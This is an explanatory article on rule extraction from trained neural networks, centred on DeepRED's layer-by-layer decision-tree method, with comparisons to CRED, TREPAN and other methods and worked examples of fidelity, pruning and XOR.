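# Extracting logic rules from trained neural networks with DeepRED and related methods

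## What does it mean to extract rules from a neural network?

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into a list of IF-THEN rules that a person can read. A neural network is a mathematical function with many numbers that training adjusts until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone with the file can look at these numbers, but they don't provide a reason that a doctor or an engineer could check for why the network classifies one patient as high-risk and another not. The extracted rules form a second, simpler model that should give the same answers as the network. DeepRED (2016), a method from the Technical University of Darmstadt, extracts rules from networks with several layers by growing decision trees from one layer to the next.

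Later writers often quote Craven's (1996) definition of the task: given a trained network and its training data, produce a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. These two goals conflict, and much of the literature is about how much of one to give up for the other.

Most of the early work dates from the 1990s. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, argued that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some capacity for explanation. They were thinking of airlines and power stations, where the user should be able to check the network's output for every possible input. Zilke's 2015 master's thesis, *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, which introduced DeepRED, adds medicine and finance, where regulators require banks to validate their risk models.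 Zilke also had a more scientific motive. Rules for single neurons could reveal hidden features, which are useful intermediate concepts that a network may form even though nobody put them into the data. For example, in a network that reads handwritten digits, one neuron might respond to a loop in the upper half of the image and another to a loop in the lower half. An eight would activate both neurons, while a nine would activate only the first.

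### Why a neuron is not already a rule

The networks in question are feedforward networks: numbers enter at one end, pass through layers of neurons and come out at the other end, without loops. The input layer simply holds the example, such as pixel values or the answers on a form. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies every input by a weight, sums the products, adds one more number (the bias) and passes the total through an activation function, which squeezes it into a fixed range. With the common sigmoid function the range is 0 to 1:

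activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ + bias

The activation then serves as an input to the next layer. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. In a classifier, each output neuron represents one class, and the network predicts the class whose neuron has the highest activation. Zilke calls a network deep if it has more than one hidden layer. In a fully connected, or dense, network, every neuron receives input from every neuron of the preceding layer, so the number of weights grows quickly. A dense layer of ten neurons on top of a 28-by-28-pixel image has 7,840 weights.

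Take a neuron with four yes/no inputs a, b, c and d (1 for yes, 0 for no), weights 4, 3, 2 and −3, and a bias of −5. With a and b on and the others off, the sum is 4 + 3 − 5 = 2 and the activation is 0.88. With only a on, the sum is −1 and the activation 0.27. If "on" means an activation above 0.5, which is the same as a positive sum, three rules describe this neuron exactly:

- IF a AND b AND NOT d THEN on
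- IF a AND c AND NOT d THEN on
- IF a AND b AND c THEN on

The neuron's inputs can offset each other. When a and b are on, turning on d switches the neuron off unless c is also on. A rule applies only when all its conditions hold, so rules can express this trade-off only by listing the combinations of inputs that turn the neuron on. The rules also discard how strongly the neuron activates. Its activation is 0.73 when all four inputs are on and 0.98 when only a, b and c are on. Both count as "on", though the next layer of the network would receive two different numbers.

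Continuous inputs make the mismatch worse. Zilke gives the example of a neuron that fires when i₁ ≥ i₂, which needs only two weights, 1 and −1. Rules built from conditions such as "i₁ > 0.3" can only split the plane parallel to its axes, so they have to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. In the worst case, a tree learner needs a separate step for every training example.

### Rule sets and the trees they come from

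A single condition on an input or an activation, such as x₁ < 20 or h₂ > 0.5, is a term. A rule joins terms with AND, and a rule set joins rules with OR. This OR of ANDs is called disjunctive normal form (DNF). The three rules for the neuron above are a DNF with nine terms. A rule applies only to examples that meet all its conditions, so rule sets usually end with a default ("ELSE class 2") for the rest. When rules for different classes apply to the same example, a ranking of the rules or a majority vote among those that apply must decide the class.

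M-of-N rules are a related, more compact format. Each fires when at least M of N listed conditions hold. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, give the example 2-of-{a, NOT b, c}, which expands into (a AND NOT b) OR (a AND c) OR (NOT b AND c). The format suits neurons because a neuron with 0/1 inputs and equal, positive weights is exactly an M-of-N rule. "At least five of these ten symptoms" is a single M-of-N rule but becomes 252 rules of five terms each in DNF.

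Most of the relevant methods get their rules from decision trees. A decision tree is a flowchart in which each internal node tests one attribute, each branch is an outcome of the test, and each leaf assigns a class. The C4.5 algorithm, which Ross Quinlan published in 1993, builds such a tree from examples. If all the examples at a node belong to one class, C4.5 makes that node a leaf. Otherwise it picks the test that best separates the classes, splits the examples by outcome, and repeats the process on each subset.

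"Best" here rests on entropy, a measure of how mixed a group of examples is. For a group S in which class j has the share pⱼ,

entropy(S) = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

which is 0 when everything belongs to one class and 1 when two classes are equally common. The information gain of a test is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the parts after it, weighted by their size. Suppose a node holds ten examples, five of each class, and the test x₁ > 20 sends four examples of the first class one way and the remaining six (one of the first class, five of the second) the other way. The entropy starts at 1. The pure part has entropy 0 and the mixed part 0.65, so the gain is 1 − 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.61.

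Gain alone can favor tests that are useless for new examples. Splitting ten patients by patient number yields ten pure groups of one, which gives the maximum gain of 1 but doesn't help classify another patient. C4.5 therefore divides the gain by the entropy of the split itself, which grows as the examples spread over more branches. This gain ratio is 0.61 / 0.97 = 0.63 for the test on x₁ and 1 / 3.32 = 0.30 for the patient number.

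To turn a tree into rules, follow each path from the root to a leaf and collect the tests along the way. Zilke illustrates this with a small tree that first tests whether x₁ exceeds 20 and, if it doesn't, looks at x₂:

- IF x₁ > 20 THEN class 1
- IF x₁ ≤ 20 AND x₂ = 1 THEN class 2
- IF x₁ ≤ 20 AND x₂ = 2 THEN class 2
- IF x₁ ≤ 20 AND x₂ = 3 THEN class 1

Every example ends up in exactly one leaf, so these rules never conflict, but they are longer than necessary. For class 1, the condition x₁ ≤ 20 in the last rule is redundant because the first rule already covers every case above 20. Trees routinely produce redundant conditions like this.

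### How far inside the network a method looks

Andrews and colleagues proposed the classification that the field still uses. It sorts methods by the form of their rules, the quality of those rules, the amount of computation they need, and how much they require of the network and its training. The fifth dimension, translucency, is how much of the network's interior a method uses, and it has become the standard way to group methods.

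A decompositional method describes the individual neurons and then combines the descriptions. An early example is KT, which LiMin Fu published in 1994. For each neuron, KT searches for sets of inputs whose weights push the sum past the threshold, then works out which inputs with negative weights must stay off for the neuron to fire. For the four-input neuron above, this kind of search produces the same three rules. KT also looks for disconfirming rules, which guarantee that a neuron stays off, such as IF NOT a THEN off, which holds here because b and c together only bring the sum to zero. Finally, KT rewrites the rules so that they refer to the network's inputs instead of hidden neurons.

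The search can be very large. In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, a review of 89 papers, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) point out that a neuron with n binary inputs can have up to 2ⁿ input sets to examine. That is 16 for four inputs and about 1.1 trillion for forty. KT uses three heuristics to limit the search. Craven and Shavlik also criticized Fu's approach and others like it for assuming that each hidden neuron behaves almost like an on/off switch, which may not be true after training.

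A pedagogical method ignores the interior and works only from inputs and outputs. The name suggests a pupil who learns from a teacher's answers, and Craven and Shavlik's own method, TREPAN, works much like that. It grows a decision tree and uses the network as an oracle, a source that returns the class for any example TREPAN submits. This cures a standing weakness of tree learners. Ordinary trees choose their lower splits from whatever handful of training examples has trickled down that far, whereas TREPAN can generate new examples that satisfy all the tests on the path and have the network label them. In the experiments it considered at least 1,000 examples before each split. TREPAN also chooses where to grow next. It expands the node with the highest value of

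reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the estimated share of examples that arrive at the node and fidelity is the estimated share of those on which tree and network already agree. Effort goes where many examples still come out wrong. The splits can be M-of-N expressions, and a cap on the number of internal nodes (15 in the experiments) keeps the tree readable.

Eclectic methods mix the two approaches. *FERNN* (Setiono and Leow, 2000) records the activations of the hidden neurons on correctly classified examples and uses C4.5 to build a tree from them. It then removes hidden neurons that don't appear in the tree and input connections with small weights, treating both as irrelevant. It turns what remains into M-of-N rules where possible and IF-THEN rules elsewhere. For continuous inputs, FERNN uses conditions such as 4.6x₃ + 4.2x₆ − 4.5x₇ > −1, which are faithful to the neuron because they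 roughly restate its computation, but may be no easier to read.

Researchers disagree about which methods count as eclectic. Zilke classifies FERNN as eclectic, while Hailesilassie (2016), in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, calls it decompositional. MofN, an algorithm from the early 1990s that groups a neuron's inputs by similar weight, is eclectic for Zilke but decompositional for El Mekkaoui and colleagues. The important distinction is whether a method examines the inside of the network at all.

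### Fidelity, accuracy and size

Accuracy is the share of examples that a model classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the rules and the network give the same answer, right or wrong. Zilke writes it, for t test examples x₁ to xₜ, as

fidelity = 1 − (1/t) Σ Δ(NN(xᵢ), rules(xᵢ))

where NN(xᵢ) is the network's class for example i, rules(xᵢ) is the class from the rules, and Δ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The true class appears nowhere in the formula. Ten invented examples show what follows from that:

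| Example | True class | Network | Rules | Rules match network? | Rules correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no | no |

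The network and the rules each classify seven of the ten examples correctly, so both have an accuracy of 70%. The rules agree with the network on eight examples, so their fidelity is 80%. Reproducing the network's mistakes on examples 4 and 9 raises the rules' fidelity, while correctly classifying example 5, which the network gets wrong, lowers it. This is appropriate when the rules are meant to explain the network, but accuracy is the relevant measure if the only goal is a good classifier.

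The accuracy of the rules can differ from that of the network by no more than the share of examples on which they disagree. But similar accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity, as Craven and Shavlik's results show. On a task of recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), the networks were right on 90.6% of test examples and the TREPAN trees on 87.6%, yet tree and network agreed on only 85.7%. On heart-disease data the accuracies were about as close, at 84.5% and 81.8%, but fidelity was 94.1%. Fidelity also depends on which examples are in the test set. If a network outputs "healthy" for 95% of patients, the rule "everyone is healthy" has 95% fidelity. Even perfect fidelity on a test set falls well short of the guarantee for every possible input that the airlines and power stations would need.

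The other half of Craven's definition, comprehensibility, is harder to pin down, and in practice researchers count something. Zilke adds up the terms in all the rules and leaves out the default rule. Craven and Shavlik count both the internal nodes of a tree and the symbols in its splits, and the two counts can point in opposite directions. On a task of finding protein-coding regions in DNA, C4.5 grew trees with 155 internal nodes on average, and ID2-of-3, a tree learner with M-of-N splits, grew trees with 66. By nodes, ID2-of-3 wins easily. By symbols it needs 455 against 155. (TREPAN came out smallest on both counts, with 10 nodes and 36 symbols.)

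The size of a rule set is at best a rough measure of how easy it is to understand. Three terms about individual pixels can be more baffling than ten about age and blood pressure, and a long rule set may still be easy to use if each prediction draws on one short rule. Zilke acknowledges the objections, which Alex Freitas had set out in 2014, and notes a proposed alternative that counts only the terms behind a given prediction. He still uses the plain term count because it is simple and nearly everyone else had used it. That is a fair reason to use it for comparing methods, but a low count doesn't establish that anyone understood the rules.

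### Parity, the standard hard case

The parity function, which appears often in this literature, is true when an odd number of its binary inputs are 1. With two inputs it is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is 1. No single neuron can compute XOR. To be on when only one input is 1, whichever it is, the neuron would need w₁ + bias > 0 and w₂ + bias > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2 × bias > 0. To be off when both inputs are 0 and when both are 1, it would need bias ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + bias ≤ 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2 × bias ≤ 0, which contradicts the first result.

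A hidden layer solves the problem. In Zilke's construction, hidden neuron h₁ has weights 7 and 7 and a bias of −10, so it is on only when both inputs are. Hidden neuron h₂ has weights −7 and −7 and a bias of 3, and is on only when both inputs are off. The output neuron again has weights −7 and −7 and a bias of 3, and is on when neither hidden neuron is. With activations rounded to 0 or 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ (both on) | h₂ (both off) | XOR |
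|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As a rule set, XOR is (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂). Parity over more inputs is just as easy to state in English, but its DNF grows quickly. With eight inputs, the shortest exact version has 128 rules of eight terms each. Parity is also hard to learn from examples with tree learners, because no single input carries any information about the answer.

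### The gap before DeepRED

For most of its history, the field dealt with networks that had one hidden layer. In 2016, Hailesilassie listed fourteen extraction algorithms and the kind of network each was tested on. Thirteen were tested on standard shallow networks, and only DeepRED on a deep one. TREPAN's test networks, for instance, had a single hidden layer of at most 40 neurons. Pedagogical methods should work at any depth because they don't use the network's internal structure, as both Hailesilassie and Zilke noted. Depth is an obstacle for decompositional methods, because each extra layer adds another set of neuron descriptions to combine with all the others.

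## How does DeepRED turn a network into rules?

DeepRED handles deep networks by applying CRED (continuous/discrete rule extractor via decision tree induction) layer by layer. Sato and Tsukimoto published CRED in 2001, and it already worked for networks with one hidden layer. Zilke chose CRED, which he didn't expect to be fast, because it might be more precise than pedagogical methods and because, in theory, it should recover even XOR from a network whose inner structure computes it.

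### CRED, for one hidden layer

CRED begins at the output. It runs C4.5 on the activations of the hidden neurons, with the class as the thing to predict. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED* (2016), adapt an example from Sato and Tsukimoto in which the resulting tree has two tests. If hidden neuron h₂ is at most 0.5, the answer is class 2. Otherwise the tree tests h₁, and the answer is class 1 if h₁ is at most 0.6 and class 2 if it's higher. Only one path leads to class 1:

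- IF h₂ > 0.5 AND h₁ ≤ 0.6 THEN class 1

This is an intermediate rule, which describes a layer using conditions on the previous layer. It is correct, but it means little to anyone who doesn't know what activates h₁ and h₂.

So CRED grows another tree for each term in the rule, this time from the network's inputs. The example has two inputs, a number i₀ and a category i₁ with the values a, b and c. For the term h₂ > 0.5, the new tree has to predict whether the term is true. Its training data could look like this (the values are invented):

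| i₀ | i₁ | Activation of h₂ | h₂ > 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | c | 0.91 | true |
| 0.20 | a | 0.64 | true |
| 0.45 | b | 0.83 | true |
| 0.30 | c | 0.12 | false |

C4.5 receives the first two columns and the last one. The activation itself is gone by then, so 0.64 and 0.91 count as the same answer. The published tree yields three rules for the term:

- IF i₀ > 0.5 THEN h₂ > 0.5
- IF i₀ ≤ 0.5 AND i₁ = a THEN h₂ > 0.5
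- IF i₀ ≤ 0.5 AND i₁ = b THEN h₂ > 0.5

The other term, h₁ ≤ 0.6, needs its own tree. Zilke assumes that this tree gives a single rule, IF i₀ ≤ 0.4 THEN h₁ ≤ 0.6.

Now CRED can replace the hidden neurons by their descriptions, a step known as substitution. The rule for class 1 requires both terms, and the first term has three alternative descriptions, so there are three combinations:

- i₀ > 0.5 AND i₀ ≤ 0.4. No number satisfies both conditions, so this combination disappears.
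- i₀ ≤ 0.5 AND i₁ = a AND i₀ ≤ 0.4. Anything up to 0.4 is also below 0.5, so the first condition is redundant.
- i₀ ≤ 0.5 AND i₁ = b AND i₀ ≤ 0.4. The first condition is again redundant.

Two rules on the inputs remain:

- IF i₀ ≤ 0.4 AND i₁ = a THEN class 1
- IF i₀ ≤ 0.4 AND i₁ = b THEN class 1

Multiplying out alternatives in this way produces only three rules when one term has three descriptions and the other has one. In general, a rule whose two terms have N₁ and N₂ descriptions becomes N₁ × N₂ rules before any clean-up, as *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates.

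Unlike KT, which searches through a neuron's weights, CRED uses no weights and only compares what goes into a neuron's layer with what comes out, example by example. DeepRED works the same way, and in the slides for their conference talk, Zilke and colleagues describe it as decompositional with respect to the neurons but pedagogical with respect to how each neuron behaves. One practical advantage is that the activation function doesn't matter. The drawback is that the trees capture only the neuron behavior that the training examples produce. If no example combined a low i₀ with i₁ = c, the tree for h₂ would have no basis for the branch that ends in "false".

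### From one hidden layer to many

A network with several hidden layers needs more rounds of trees between the output and the inputs. For a chosen class, the procedure in Zilke and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Write down one initial rule: IF the output neuron for this class is above 0.5 THEN predict this class.
2. Run the training examples through the network and record the activation of every neuron.
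3. Collect the terms from the IF parts of the newest rules and remove duplicates. In the first round there is only one term, the condition on the output neuron.
4. For each term, label every training example true or false, depending on whether the recorded activation satisfies the term. Then run C4.5 to predict that label from the activations in the preceding layer, and turn the tree into intermediate rules.
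5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 one layer closer to the input, until the newest rules contain only conditions on the inputs.
6. Merge the rules for the output with the rules for the last hidden layer by substitution, delete what is impossible or redundant, and continue with the next layer down until no hidden neuron remains.

For a network with k hidden layers, steps 3 and 4 run k + 1 times. When k = 1, the procedure is CRED. If the problem has several classes, the whole procedure runs once per class and produces a separate rule set for each.

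Removing duplicates in step 3 saves a good deal of work because the same split point, such as h₂ > 0.5, can appear in many rules, and DeepRED then needs only one tree for it. Each run of C4.5 still uses all the training examples, so DeepRED is slow on large training sets.

The slides include sample rules for a network with two hidden layers. If h(2,1) stands for the first neuron in the second hidden layer, some of them read:

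- IF h(2,1) > 0.6 AND h(2,4) > 0.3 THEN class 0
- IF h(1,2) ≤ 0.4 AND h(1,1) ≤ 0.4 THEN h(2,1) > 0.6
- IF h(1,2) > 0.4 AND h(1,10) > 0.1 THEN h(2,4) > 0.3
- IF x₁ > 0.5 AND x₂ > 0.6 THEN h(1,1) ≤ 0.4

Substituting the second and third rules into the first produces a rule that requires h(1,2) to be both at most 0.4 and above 0.4. DeepRED deletes this rule immediately, so it never has to express the rule's conditions in terms of x₁ and x₂. (If these were the only rules for the two terms, class 0 would have no rule, but a real tree usually supplies several rules per term, and other combinations survive.) The order of merging matters because working down from the output and deleting contradictions after every layer removes them while the rules are still fairly short. Zilke and colleagues report that these deletions drastically reduce computing time and memory use.

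DeepRED otherwise does little clean-up. Within a rule, it shortens i₁ > 0.4 AND i₁ > 0.5 to i₁ > 0.5, but it doesn't rewrite or prune the rule set as a whole. A condition that is redundant only because of another rule therefore stays in and counts towards the size of the rule set.

The initial rule also differs slightly from how the network classifies. The networks in the 2016 experiments choose the class whose output neuron has the highest activation, whereas the rule requires an activation above 0.5. If the outputs are 0.4 and 0.3, the network predicts the first class, but the initial rule doesn't apply. A well-trained classifier mostly produces outputs close to 0 and 1, where the two criteria agree, but C4.5 starts with the wrong label for any example on which they differ.

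*xDNN(ASP)* (2026), a system that expresses its explanations in a form of logic programming, still uses DeepRED's central step of running a tree learner on the activations of one layer to describe conditions on the next. It uses C5.0, the successor of C4.5, and keeps only the intermediate rules that conclude that the condition is true.

### When the trees stop growing

Zilke and colleagues limit each C4.5 tree in DeepRED to two-way splits and a depth of ten, rather than letting it split until every leaf is pure, because every extra leaf in one layer can multiply the number of rules after merging. A tree of depth ten can still have up to 1,024 leaves, each a potential rule with ten terms. Two adjustable parameters stop most trees before they reach that depth.

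The first parameter, class dominance, is the share of examples at a node that must have the same answer for C4.5 to stop splitting. If 100 examples reach a node and the term is true for 93 of them, a class dominance of 92% makes the node a leaf that predicts "true" for all 100. At 95%, C4.5 continues to split. The second parameter, minimum data size, is a percentage of the examples at the root. With 20,000 training examples and a minimum of 2%, any node with fewer than 400 examples becomes a leaf that predicts the majority answer. With 150 training examples, 2% is only three, so the setting does little to limit the size of a tree grown from a small data set.

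A low class dominance threshold can eliminate rare conditions. If a term is true for only 5% of the training examples, then 95% of them already have the same class at the root. A threshold of 92% stops the tree before its first split, leaving a single leaf that always predicts "false". The tree then doesn't describe when the term is true, so any rule that needs the term presumably drops out during merging. At 99% the tree would grow normally. The lower threshold thus removes parts of the network's logic that few examples depend on, which may be acceptable in a summary but not in a safety check.

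Every leaf that isn't pure is an approximation. A tree for the last hidden layer gets some examples wrong, and the trees below it add their own errors when they describe its split points, so errors have more chances to accumulate in networks with more layers. Zilke cites a 1995 warning by Sebastian Thrun that approximate extraction methods can suffer from such cumulative errors.

### Pruning the inputs

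DeepRED can optionally prune the network's inputs before it builds any decision trees. This step comes from RxREN (rule extraction by reverse engineering the neural network), a pedagogical method from about four years earlier. After pruning, RxREN builds rules from the examples that the network misclassifies when an input is removed, but DeepRED uses only the pruning step.

The procedure sets one input at a time to zero for all examples and counts how many the network then misclassifies. An input is insignificant if zeroing it causes few errors. RxREN removes inputs one by one, starting with the least significant, as long as the network's accuracy doesn't fall by more than a permitted amount. If several inputs tie for least significant, it removes them together. To remove an input, the procedure sets all the weights between it and the first hidden layer to zero, without retraining the network.

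Zilke tried this first on a network with two hidden layers and 784 inputs, the pixels of a handwritten digit:

| Inputs left | Error on training set | Error on test set |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.89% | 4.67% |
| 657 | 0.88% | 4.63% |
| 580 | 1.32% | 4.95% |
| 465 | 4.37% | 6.84% |
| 355 | 11.62% | 12.45% |

The network performed slightly better without 127 of its pixels. This surprised Zilke, who would have expected an improvement only after retraining. Some of those pixels may be blank in nearly every image, and setting a blank pixel to zero changes nothing. Removing 204 pixels, about a quarter of the total, raised the test error by less than 0.3 percentage points. Removing more pixels quickly increased the losses, and a limit of 5 percentage points on the drop in accuracy would have stopped the pruning at 465 inputs.

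For a parity function, the same test correctly keeps every input. Setting any input to zero flips the correct answer for every example in which that input was 1, which is about half of them.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues distinguish DeepRED from CRED and similar methods because of its pruning stage. They call the other methods post-hoc because they take the finished network as it is. The distinction is small, since pruning is optional and involves no retraining. But rules extracted after pruning describe the altered network, which can disagree with the original on some examples.

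### Which neurons appear in the rules

DeepRED also prunes the network without a separate step, because it grows trees only for terms that already occur in the rules for the layer above. If a hidden neuron appears in none of those rules, DeepRED never describes it, and everything that feeds only into it drops out as well. In the CRED example, the network could have had a third hidden neuron, h₃, that appeared nowhere in the result.

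This is essentially how FERNN identifies relevant hidden neurons, and Zilke arrived at it while trying to adapt FERNN to deep networks. His first idea was to give C4.5 the activations of all hidden layers at once. He suspected that the tree would favor neurons in the last hidden layer, which is closest to the output, and a first test on a network with two hidden layers confirmed this. His second idea was to do what DeepRED already did, which was to find the relevant neurons in the last hidden layer and then, one split point at a time, the neurons they depend on in the layer before.

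A neuron's absence from the rules is weak evidence that the network doesn't need it. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, C4.5 splits on whichever gives the slightly better gain ratio and may never use the other, though both contribute to the sum in the next layer.

Zilke also tried pruning deep networks as FERNN does, by removing connections with small weights, but gave this up because with sufficiently large data sets it identified no irrelevant inputs for most hidden neurons. DeepRED therefore has no way to prune connections between hidden layers, and every tree can use any neuron in the preceding layer.

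The intermediate rules are also useful by themselves. They are the only part of DeepRED's output that could reveal the hidden features Zilke hoped to find. He describes three ways to use them, or any other extraction method, to study a single neuron:

- To describe a neuron by its direct inputs, run one step of the procedure, with the activations of the preceding layer as data. If someone already knows what those inputs stand for, this may be enough. In the XOR network, it is easy to see what the output neuron does once it's clear that one of its inputs means "both on" and the other "both off".
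- To describe a neuron by the network's inputs, cut off all the layers behind it, so that the neuron becomes an output, and extract rules as usual.
- To find out how a hidden layer affects the answer, cut off the layers in front of it and treat its activations as the inputs.

Each description of this kind covers one threshold on a neuron's activation, not the neuron's behavior as a whole. DeepRED describes when h₂ exceeds 0.5 because C4.5 split the neuron's activation at that value. If another rule splits h₂ at 0.8, DeepRED builds a separate tree for that condition.

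DeepRED discards the intermediate rules after merging, so nobody could tell from the finished rule IF i₀ ≤ 0.4 AND i₁ = a THEN class 1 that two hidden neurons were involved. Zilke considered a variant that would use brackets to preserve the origin of each part, which here would give (i₀ ≤ 0.5 AND i₁ = a) AND (i₀ ≤ 0.4), but left it for future work. The rules would be longer, because deleting the redundant i₀ ≤ 0.5 would falsify the description of h₂, and the nested brackets would get harder to follow with each further layer.

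### The 2016 evaluation

Most of what the literature reports about DeepRED's performance goes back to one set of experiments, which appears in both the thesis and the 2016 paper. Zilke and colleagues couldn't easily find trained networks to test, because researchers usually published a network's structure and accuracy but not its weights. They trained four networks themselves and built the fifth by hand:

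| Network | Neurons per layer | Training examples | Test examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 784-10-5-2 | 12,056 | 2,195 | 98.8% |
| Letter | 16-40-30-26 | 1,239 | 438 | 97.3% |
| Artif-I | 5-10-5-2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 99.4% |
| Artif-II | 5-10-5-2 | 3,348 | 1,652 | 99.0% |
| XOR | 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 | 150 | 106 | 100% |

The first number in each structure is the number of inputs, and the last is the number of output neurons. All five networks are small; the largest, for digits, has 7,900 weights.

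The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which the authors reduced to a two-class task with about equally many examples in each class. The letter data describe images of capital letters using 16 whole numbers between 0 and 15. The network learned all 26 letters from 15,000 examples, and the authors then cut the data down to one letter against a sample of the others. The XOR network computes parity over eight inputs. Zilke built it by hand because training one wasn't trivial, and DeepRED's best rules reproduced it without error.

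The two artificial data sets have known definitions, so it's possible to compare the extracted rules with the truth. Both have five inputs. The first, x₁, is 0, 0.5 or 1, while x₂ takes one of five values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the other three can be any number between 0 and 1. In artif-I, an example belongs to one class if at least one of these conditions holds, and otherwise to the other class:

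- x₁ = x₂
- x₁ > x₂ AND x₃ > 0.4
- x₃ > x₄ AND x₄ > x₅ AND x₂ > 0

Artif-II replaces the last condition with x₅ > 0.8, which makes x₄ irrelevant. The authors intended artif-I to be hard for decision trees, because it compares continuous inputs with each other, and artif-II to be easy.

The hard part of artif-I is the third condition, which compares x₃, x₄ and x₅, but it alone decides the class in only about 7% of cases when the inputs are drawn evenly from their ranges. Rules that ignored it would still be right about 93% of the time, so a method could reach a fidelity in the low nineties without capturing that comparison.

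For each network, the authors varied three things:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Class dominance and minimum data size | 92% and 2%; 95% and 1%; 99% and 0% |
| Permitted loss of accuracy from input pruning | no pruning; 5%; 10% |
| Share of the training data available for extraction | 10%; 25%; 50%; 100% |

That makes 36 combinations per network and 180 in all. They extracted rules only for the first output neuron and used the default rule for the other class. They also discarded every run in which pruning was on but removed no inputs. This left only the 12 runs without pruning for XOR, and 141 runs in total.

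The baseline for comparison was C4.5 alone. It used the same training inputs, labeled with the network's predictions instead of the true classes, and built one tree that predicted the class directly from the inputs. It had the same stopping parameters, two-way splits and maximum depth as the trees inside DeepRED. It had no pruning to vary, so it needed 12 runs per network. Both methods use C4.5 to build trees, so differences between their results mostly reflect what DeepRED gains or loses by going through the hidden layers.

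This baseline is a weak representative of pedagogical methods, though. It uses only the training examples, whereas TREPAN would have generated new ones for the network to label, and Zilke himself cites a 2006 finding by Johansson and colleagues that such extra examples improve the extracted rules. He had found a working copy of TREPAN, the only method he reviewed that still had usable software, but he didn't include it in the comparison. The experiments therefore don't show whether DeepRED is better than the best pedagogical methods of its time.

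Each run used the high-performance computer of the Technical University of Darmstadt and was limited to 10,000 MB of memory and 24 hours. The authors had expected some extractions to be intractable, especially with many inputs, and 65 of the 141 runs hit one of the two limits.

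## How did DeepRED recover XOR?

DeepRED's best-known result comes from an eight-input parity network that Zilke built by hand. The network has five hidden layers, in an 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 layout. Gonzalez, who later worked on DeepRED at the same university, points out that no neuron has more than two incoming or two outgoing connections. The network has 44 weights, compared with 128 (not counting biases) in a fully connected network with the same layout.

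The network works by repeating the two-input XOR. It applies XOR to four pairs of inputs, then to two pairs of the results, then to the last two results:

| Layer | Neurons | What turns them on |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden 1 | 8 | For each pair of inputs, one neuron for "both on" and one for "both off" |
| Hidden 2 | 4 | Exactly one input of the pair is on |
| Hidden 3 | 4 | "Both on" and "both off" again, for pairs of neurons in hidden 2 |
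| Hidden 4 | 2 | An odd number of inputs are on in this half of the eight |
| Hidden 5 | 2 | Both halves are odd; both halves are even |
| Output | 2 | The total is odd; the total is even |

Each block is Zilke's two-input XOR network, with a "both on" neuron h₁ (weights 7 and 7, bias −10), a "both off" neuron h₂ (weights −7 and −7, bias 3) and an XOR neuron on top with the same weights and bias as h₂. Without rounding, the activations are:

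| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | XOR neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.953 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.927 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.927 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.00002 | 0.020 |

For x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, for example, h₁ receives 7 − 10 = −3 and h₂ receives −7 + 3 = −4. The XOR neuron then receives 3 − 7 × (0.047 + 0.018) = 2.54 and outputs 0.927. The next block gets 0.93 and 0.02 instead of the ideal 1 and 0, but its XOR neuron still outputs about 0.93 or 0.03, and so does the last one.

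### Easy trees in place of a hard one

To describe one of these blocks, DeepRED first grows a tree that predicts from the activations of h₁ and h₂ whether the XOR neuron is above 0.5. Of the four input combinations, two turn the neuron on. Splitting on h₁ at about 0.5 separates one of the "off" cases (both inputs on) from the other three, which is an information gain of 0.31. Splitting the rest on h₂ finishes the job. One path leads to "on":

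- IF h₁ ≤ 0.5 AND h₂ ≤ 0.5 THEN XOR neuron > 0.5

DeepRED then needs a tree for each of the two terms. The neuron h₁ is on only when both inputs are, so a split on x₁ already settles every case with x₁ = 0. The gain is again 0.31, and a split on x₂ settles the rest. The tree for h₂ works the same way. Together they give four rules:

- IF x₁ = 0 THEN h₁ ≤ 0.5
- IF x₁ = 1 AND x₂ = 0 THEN h₁ ≤ 0.5
- IF x₁ = 1 THEN h₂ ≤ 0.5
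- IF x₁ = 0 AND x₂ = 1 THEN h₂ ≤ 0.5

Two descriptions of h₁ and two of h₂ make four combinations. Two of them require x₁ to be both 0 and 1, so DeepRED deletes them. After the removal of repeated terms, the other two are the XOR function:

- IF x₁ = 0 AND x₂ = 1 THEN XOR neuron > 0.5
- IF x₁ = 1 AND x₂ = 0 THEN XOR neuron > 0.5

DeepRED recovered XOR by combining rules from decision trees that each learned a simpler function, so no single tree had to learn XOR. One tree learned "neither input is on", one learned "not both on" and one learned "not both off". For each of these functions, the first split already separates some of the cases.

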